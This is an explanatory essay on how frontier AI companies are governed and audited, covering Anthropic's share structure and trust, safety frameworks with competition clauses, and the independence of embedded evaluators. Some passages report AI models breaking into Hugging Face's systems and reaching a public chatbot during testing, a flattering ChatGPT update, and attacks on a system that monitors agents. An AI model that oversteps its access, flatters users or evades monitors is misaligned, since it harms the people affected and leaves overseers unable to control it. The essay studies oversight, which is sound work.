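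The trustees themselves would have trouble acting in time. They can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and can only replace directors, who could then dismiss him. According to loops, Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But an ordinary launch might give them much less warning. They might have only a few weeks to learn about the danger, judge disputed test results and find new directors.

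Anthropic has already held a model back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders cite this in their letter to investors as an example of moving slowly for safety. The decision is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue, but it is little evidence about the trust, which apparently had no dispute to settle.

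### The case for insulation and the case against it

Anthropic's defenders mainly argue that shareholders can't force the company to abandon its mission. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the danger with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, and the founders could vote it down.

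Insulation needn't be bad for investors either. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The special shares may not be the reason, since the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them, but the results make it harder to argue that investors need votes to earn a good return.

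Anthropic also spreads power more widely than most founder-controlled companies. It takes four people to direct the F share, and they can't choose most of the board. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times. The share structure makes his promise to resist business pressure more believable than it would be from the head of an ordinary listed company.

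Founder control doesn't make Anthropic's commitment to the public good enforceable. If the founders give in to pressure for profit, Class A shareholders can't replace them "regardless of how they vote," according to the filing, and the public has no vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Outside shareholders sometimes notice dangers that founders would rather ignore, and a company that shields itself from investors' demands for profit also shields itself from their warnings.

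The contracts behind Anthropic's listing leave it exposed to financial pressure even though it is insulated from voters. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, and Zinner notes that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. These contracts cover missed rent and the conditions for further financing. Zinner adds that having such rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

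The trustees are the other weak point. At the time of the filing there were four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Two had joined since June. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The first trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government.

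Mowshowitz may underrate outsiders. A central banker has practice making unpopular decisions with incomplete data, and someone from outside the industry is less likely to share its enthusiasms. Still, none of the four could easily check an engineer's claim that a model is safe. They could hire people who can, and whether they do will probably matter more than their own qualifications. The four have also never publicly overruled the founders. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

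The other frontier companies have no comparable trust or foundation. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority at Google's parent company, Alphabet. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands. SpaceX's board would therefore be in a weak position to stop him if he wanted to release a profitable model.

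## Reading safety promises

Ownership settles who at a company can withhold a model, while a safety framework is supposed to tell outsiders in advance when they will. The frontier companies mostly published these frameworks before any law required them, and they can still rewrite them. Five questions help to show how far a promise commits the company that makes it:

1. What triggers it?
2. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred?
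3. What must the company do then?
4. Who can waive or rewrite the promise?
5. What happens if the company breaks it?

A company that promises never to release a model that is "too dangerous" has promised very little, because it decides what the phrase means and can change its mind. Suppose it instead promises to withhold any model that gives working instructions for a weapon in more than one in 1,000 trials, lets an outside laboratory run the trials, and signs a contract to pay $100 million to a medical charity if it breaks its word. Outsiders could check that promise, and the company would lose money by breaking it.

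### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

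An appendix about competitors contains what remains of the pledge. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have helped double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

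Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. They also wouldn't apply to a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic separately promises to keep its protections against that danger at least as strong as they are now.

The company publishes risk reports every three to six months, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether each report assesses the risks adequately. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. This gives the trustees a say in some decisions without their having to replace any directors. They can also demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. But the officer interprets the policy, and so may also decide whether a report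 relies on competitors' risks heavily enough to need the trustees' approval. The board must consult the trustees before changing the policy but doesn't need their approval.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, including the one that gave the trustees power over outside reviews. Others came at a convenient time for the company. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before releasing the first model it applied the standard to. The company argued that criminals were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal a copy. That may well be right, and the policy's changelog records the change, but a standard does little to constrain a company that can loosen it days before it applies.

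Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and the company must investigate and tell the board about any serious case, though it doesn't have to tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Anthropic (2026) has disclosed some early lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but a promise is weak if the company that made it can extend a deadline after missing it.

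### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be enough. This promise is firmer than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but OpenAI can end the halt by specifying those safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

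In August 2026, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Much of its research involving Astra also stayed paused until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards it required. By November, the company was supplying another model rated Critical to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

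It's hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. It halted some work but apparently not all, and the framework doesn't define "further development." OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

OpenAI's practice may still have become stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements, including "safety cases" (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online in April 2025, complained that the company hadn't said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Safety cases could answer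 that complaint if OpenAI published them and said how strong the evidence must be.

### Clauses that yield to competition

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works much like OpenAI's. The company tests its models for "critical capability levels," and its internal councils decide whether the precautions are adequate. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. But Google stated in the February 2025 version that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

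All three companies therefore allow for competition, though they start from different positions:

| Company | Starting position | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (for highly capable models) | No promise to delay | Evidence of a clear lead, or that all close competitors are safe |
| OpenAI | Full safeguards | Confirmation that a competitor has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
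| Google DeepMind | Follows its framework | Possibly, other companies' failure to adopt similar measures |

OpenAI will lower its safeguards only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly admits the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor and share information to prove it.

Anthropic justifies its clause by arguing that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company may lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as the one between companies A and B. It's a good reason for one company not to promise too much, but it causes trouble when every company follows the same reasoning.

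Suppose five companies sell models that could help with cyberattacks, and attackers always use the one with the weakest safeguards. Four companies block 90% of attempts and the fifth blocks 30%, so 70% of attempts succeed. If one of the four starts blocking only 31%, attackers will still use the fifth company's model and 70% of attempts will still succeed. The cut adds no risk, so it could satisfy OpenAI's conditions. The other three companies can then make the same cut for the same reason.

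Later, a court orders the fifth company to block 90% of attempts as well. If the other companies had kept their safeguards, the share of attacks that succeed would have fallen from 70% to 10%. Because they cut them, it falls only to 69%. Each cut was harmless when the company made it, but together the cuts removed nearly all the benefit of fixing the worst model.

Conditional promises can still be useful. Two companies in a race need to tell each other "I'll test if you do", provided that each can check. When they can't check, the default matters a lot. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place if it is unsure what its competitors are doing, whereas Anthropic is free to continue if it is unsure. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of proving that it is safe. The chance that all five do is about 33%, so Anthropic's promise to match them would usually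 not apply.

A better clause would keep the safeguards until an outsider confirmed that a competitor had weaker ones, and would restore them once the competitor improved its own. Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that common standards are meant to stop cautious companies from falling behind.

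The proposal is still far from an enforceable promise. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

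### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed a joint commitment with Elon Musk and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to Alaska Native News, the commitment has four layers of control: internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, internal teams that check whether the safeguards work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that hears about problems and how the company fixed them.

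The accord applies all the time, so it doesn't need a trigger, but none of its four layers includes a finding that would oblige a company to stop. The company chooses its own controls and auditors, and the last layer is a committee of its own board. Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that he also called it "almost a constitution." Unlike most constitutions, the accord doesn't specify what happens when someone violates it.

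Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, called it "a start." An auditor can find faults that a company has missed, and a board that hears about them will have a harder time claiming later that it didn't know. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Among other things, she wants companies to be required to fix what the testers find.

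A law can give a company's own promise some force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in from sales about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but a court finding against a company would also embarrass it.

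A company's best-known safety policy may not be the legally enforceable one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A company might therefore break its voluntary policy without breaking the one a state can enforce, so legislators should read both.

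### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the companies had made to the Biden White House from July 2023 onwards. They wrote a detailed marking scheme for each commitment and applied it to what the companies had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. This doesn't prove that their security was bad, because a company that protected its weights well but revealed nothing about it would also have scored zero.

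At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, which shows that much of the needed improvement was feasible. The assessment covered only the written frameworks, not whether companies followed them.

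The Seoul promise, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed, contained no exception for competition. It is hard to see how that promise fits with the companies' current clauses.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers both policies and conduct. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The grades are partly subjective and predate both Anthropic's rewritten policy and the pauses of 2026.

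### When commerce prevailed, or seemed to

A company that scores well on disclosure may still not keep its most expensive promises. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The team's two leaders left that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

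OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to supply the computing power, because it had never promised a share for each year. Announcing the figure brought OpenAI good publicity and probably good researchers. But outsiders couldn't see how the company divided its computers between research and products, so neither publicity nor the fear of a lawsuit gave it much reason to keep the promise.

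Testing time is a less clear case. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI shortened the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some testers had only days to examine newer models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said it had made its tests more efficient. Its framework sets no minimum testing time and favours automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, so a short test doesn't break any promise in it. Whether the shorter tests made the models more dangerous depends on what longer tests would have found. Liability may give companies a reason to test for longer, since a family that sued OpenAI in 2025 over a teenager's suicide cited the shortened tests in its complaint.

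In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse some foolish and harmful ideas. OpenAI later said it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched the update because its measurements looked good and users in trials seemed to like it. This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict.

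OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, after users posted embarrassing examples. Publicity probably explains the speed, though the company may also have been worried about vulnerable users. OpenAI's framework did not help, because it covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Pauses and withheld models

Companies have also made real sacrifices for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI's partial pause in August followed, although Axios reports that the company denied it was simply reacting to the breach. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom links this pause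 to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

Safety is a plausible explanation, partly because the changes were expensive and likely to outlast the news coverage. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. But fear of liability would have led to much the same decisions. A company that knew its agents could break into other people's systems and kept training them the same way would have a poor defence against a negligence claim. The bad publicity also gave OpenAI a reason to act. Because all three motives favoured a pause, the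 pause reveals little about what OpenAI would do if nobody outside the company knew about a danger.

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. That decision is better evidence of concern for safety than a promise, because the company acted on what the model might do. But a limited release can also reduce the risk of lawsuits, and it advertises the model's power to the customers who can get it.

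On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 employees are also moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei pointed out that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

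Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing for its listing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did, so in this case it did more than he had expected from its documents.

The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. Amodei announced it in an essay calling for laws to slow every developer, and the delay made that request more credible. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at the doubled pace would bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old one.

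Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Nobody outside the company knows what would satisfy it, and a competitor may have released a better model by then.

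## Choosing and paying auditors

An outside auditor could tell the public whether a company had kept its safety promises. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire another next year, the auditor has much the same reason as the company to find nothing wrong.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault, and reporting it carries a 40% chance of losing a client worth $10 million in future fees. Reporting the fault then costs the auditor $4 million on average. Hiding it carries a 2% chance of being caught and losing a licence worth $30 million, which costs only $0.6 million on average. Few auditors probably ever do this calculation, but the experiment with accountants and imaginary clients suggests that they favour whoever hired them even without it. If somebody other than the client chose and paid the auditor, reporting the fault would cost the auditor nothing. If inspectors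 also rechecked one report in five, hiding the fault would cost $6 million on average.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to grade those securities, and many with top grades later collapsed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

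### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also ran the best available test of a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

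The researchers and the board changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
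- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how the old system worked, the researchers also ordered rechecks at some of the other plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the rechecks.

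Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also became cleaner, though this result is weaker. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three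 percentage points, which could also be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution the most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. The pollution that auditors reported did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, auditors and recheckers began to collude.

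### What carries over to AI

Assignment and payment could carry over most easily. A public agency could charge every frontier company a levy, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them to companies. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, the agency would have $50 million a year to spend, and Anthropic's share would be less than its recent sales in an hour and a half.

Rechecks are harder for AI, because many AI risks lack the kind of measured standard that pollution has. One of the limits in Gujarat was 30 milligrams per litre for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, and two competent laboratories that sample the same outlet should get similar results. Some AI tests are nearly as simple. A second team can give the same version of a model the same 3,000 requests for weapon instructions and count how many it answers. But no instrument measures whether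 a model would secretly work against its developer, and two good teams might honestly disagree about it. A bonus for matching the other team's answer could then reward auditors for guessing what the other team will say.

For risks like this, the agency could instead check whether the auditor ran the tests it described and reported the failures. It could also hide a known fault in a test model and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it.

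Random assignment would offer less protection in AI than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year. Only a handful of groups can examine a frontier model properly, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

The biggest difference may be that the pollution board could close a plant, so honest readings gave the owners a reason to clean up. If no authority can act on an honest AI audit, the audit can still embarrass the company, but that may not be enough to make it hold back a profitable model.

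### Who chooses and pays the evaluators now

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments," as Rubio-Licht reports. These teams are now called embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would have them too, and the White House accord later that month called for outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators.

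The evaluator METR doesn't accept payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. It can afford to refuse fees because donors fund it generously. Its *Updates* records about $71 million of funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Refusing fees doesn't make METR fully independent, because it still needs the companies to give it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the design of the pilot it describes. METR let companies drop out without a public announcement and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would depend less on good relations with the companies.

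Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, working through its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. This arrangement is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the reformed one. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could survive the loss of an audit fee more easily than a small laboratory could, but a harsh report might damage the joint business.

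Elon Musk has suggested that the leading companies test each other's models, Rubio-Licht reports. A competitor has the skill to find faults and no wish to please its rival. But it would have a reason to exaggerate what it found, and it might learn commercial secrets. Two companies that expected to test each other repeatedly might also agree to be lenient. Competitors would be more useful suggesting tests to an independent auditor.

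### Access and publication

An evaluator who has full access but cannot publish any findings is working as a consultant, not an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asked people not to describe METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as auditing. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations, partly because it was all done under non-disclosure agreements.

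The terms have improved since then, though not everywhere. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic then became more open. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The details come from Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares five of the arrangements:

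| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access much like that of the company's own risk teams | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly subvert their developer's intentions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
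| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the five. Six of its employees have desks and computers there. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, but Anthropic can't veto their findings.

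METR is also OpenAI's fourth evaluator, with a much narrower job. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR had proposed a broader survey that included internal incidents. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. They also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz and several former OpenAI researchers think these arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI could reasonably answer that these are pilots and that it can still widen them.

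Even limited access can produce results. In October, one employee from METR and one from the research group Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in three weeks of attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

Readers should check what such reviews cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the earlier Anthropic report it covers relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. METR had seen some of that evidence but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

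In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replies that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He may be right about a full audit, but six people can do a good deal if they choose which records to examine.

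### Serious findings and rotation

If an evaluator learns that a model has escaped its controls, waiting four months for the final report could be dangerous, but publishing the details at once might help someone exploit the fault. The contract or the law should require the evaluator to tell the company's board and a public authority immediately, perhaps within 24 hours, and publish later. If telling them is optional, the evaluator will worry about losing access.

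Apollo's agreement shows how an auditor can be prevented from publishing a finding. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it about a hidden incident only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

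Rotation is supposed to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. Gujarat's three-year limit evidently didn't prevent false reports, probably because the plant could also pick the next auditor. Very short contracts give evaluators who hope for a follow-on contract a reason to be agreeable throughout the first. Apollo's contract lasts four months and Transluce's first assessment six weeks, with a longer one planned for early 2027. A fixed term of about three years, which the company can't cut short, would give evaluators time to learn the systems and less to fear from the client. The agency that assigns them could then replace half the team at a time, so that some evaluators always know the systems already.

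### What the laws would change

Voluntary audits can stop when a company dislikes the results. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits. Some AI companies want a mandate too. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei called in June for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model.

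Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Companies would therefore have had good reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have had reason to compete for customers. The attorney general could have revoked a licence, much as Gujarat's board could revoke a certificate, but that threat is unlikely to be enough without regular rechecks.

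AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to notice an auditor with a bad record, but it doesn't change who hires or pays the auditor.

Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, requires annual audits from 2028. This means a company can't stop its audits after a bad one, and the steady demand should encourage more people to become auditors. But a developer that can choose its auditor can still replace a strict one. An agency could fix this without rewriting the whole law, by assigning each developer an auditor from an approved list and collecting the fee itself.

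### Employees as a source

Even if a company chooses its auditors, it can't easily choose which employees will object to something. Employees often know about a problem long before any outsider does, and they can tell an auditor which records to ask for.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. For some, the shares were most of what they owned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat.

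In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn." They wanted companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also argued that companies shouldn't punish people for publishing information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed.

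California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives whistleblowers partial protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. The Act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An engineer in another department may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected lawbreaking.

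Leaving out evaluators could be a serious omission. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI says the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, and an embedded evaluator learns much less from frightened employees. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of people employees may safely report to.

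There is no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law, and stop companies from making them waive that protection. The letter to Senate leaders still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

### Secrets and security

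Companies have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor and might help a criminal. An evaluator that works for several companies is also an attractive target because it holds secrets from all of them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

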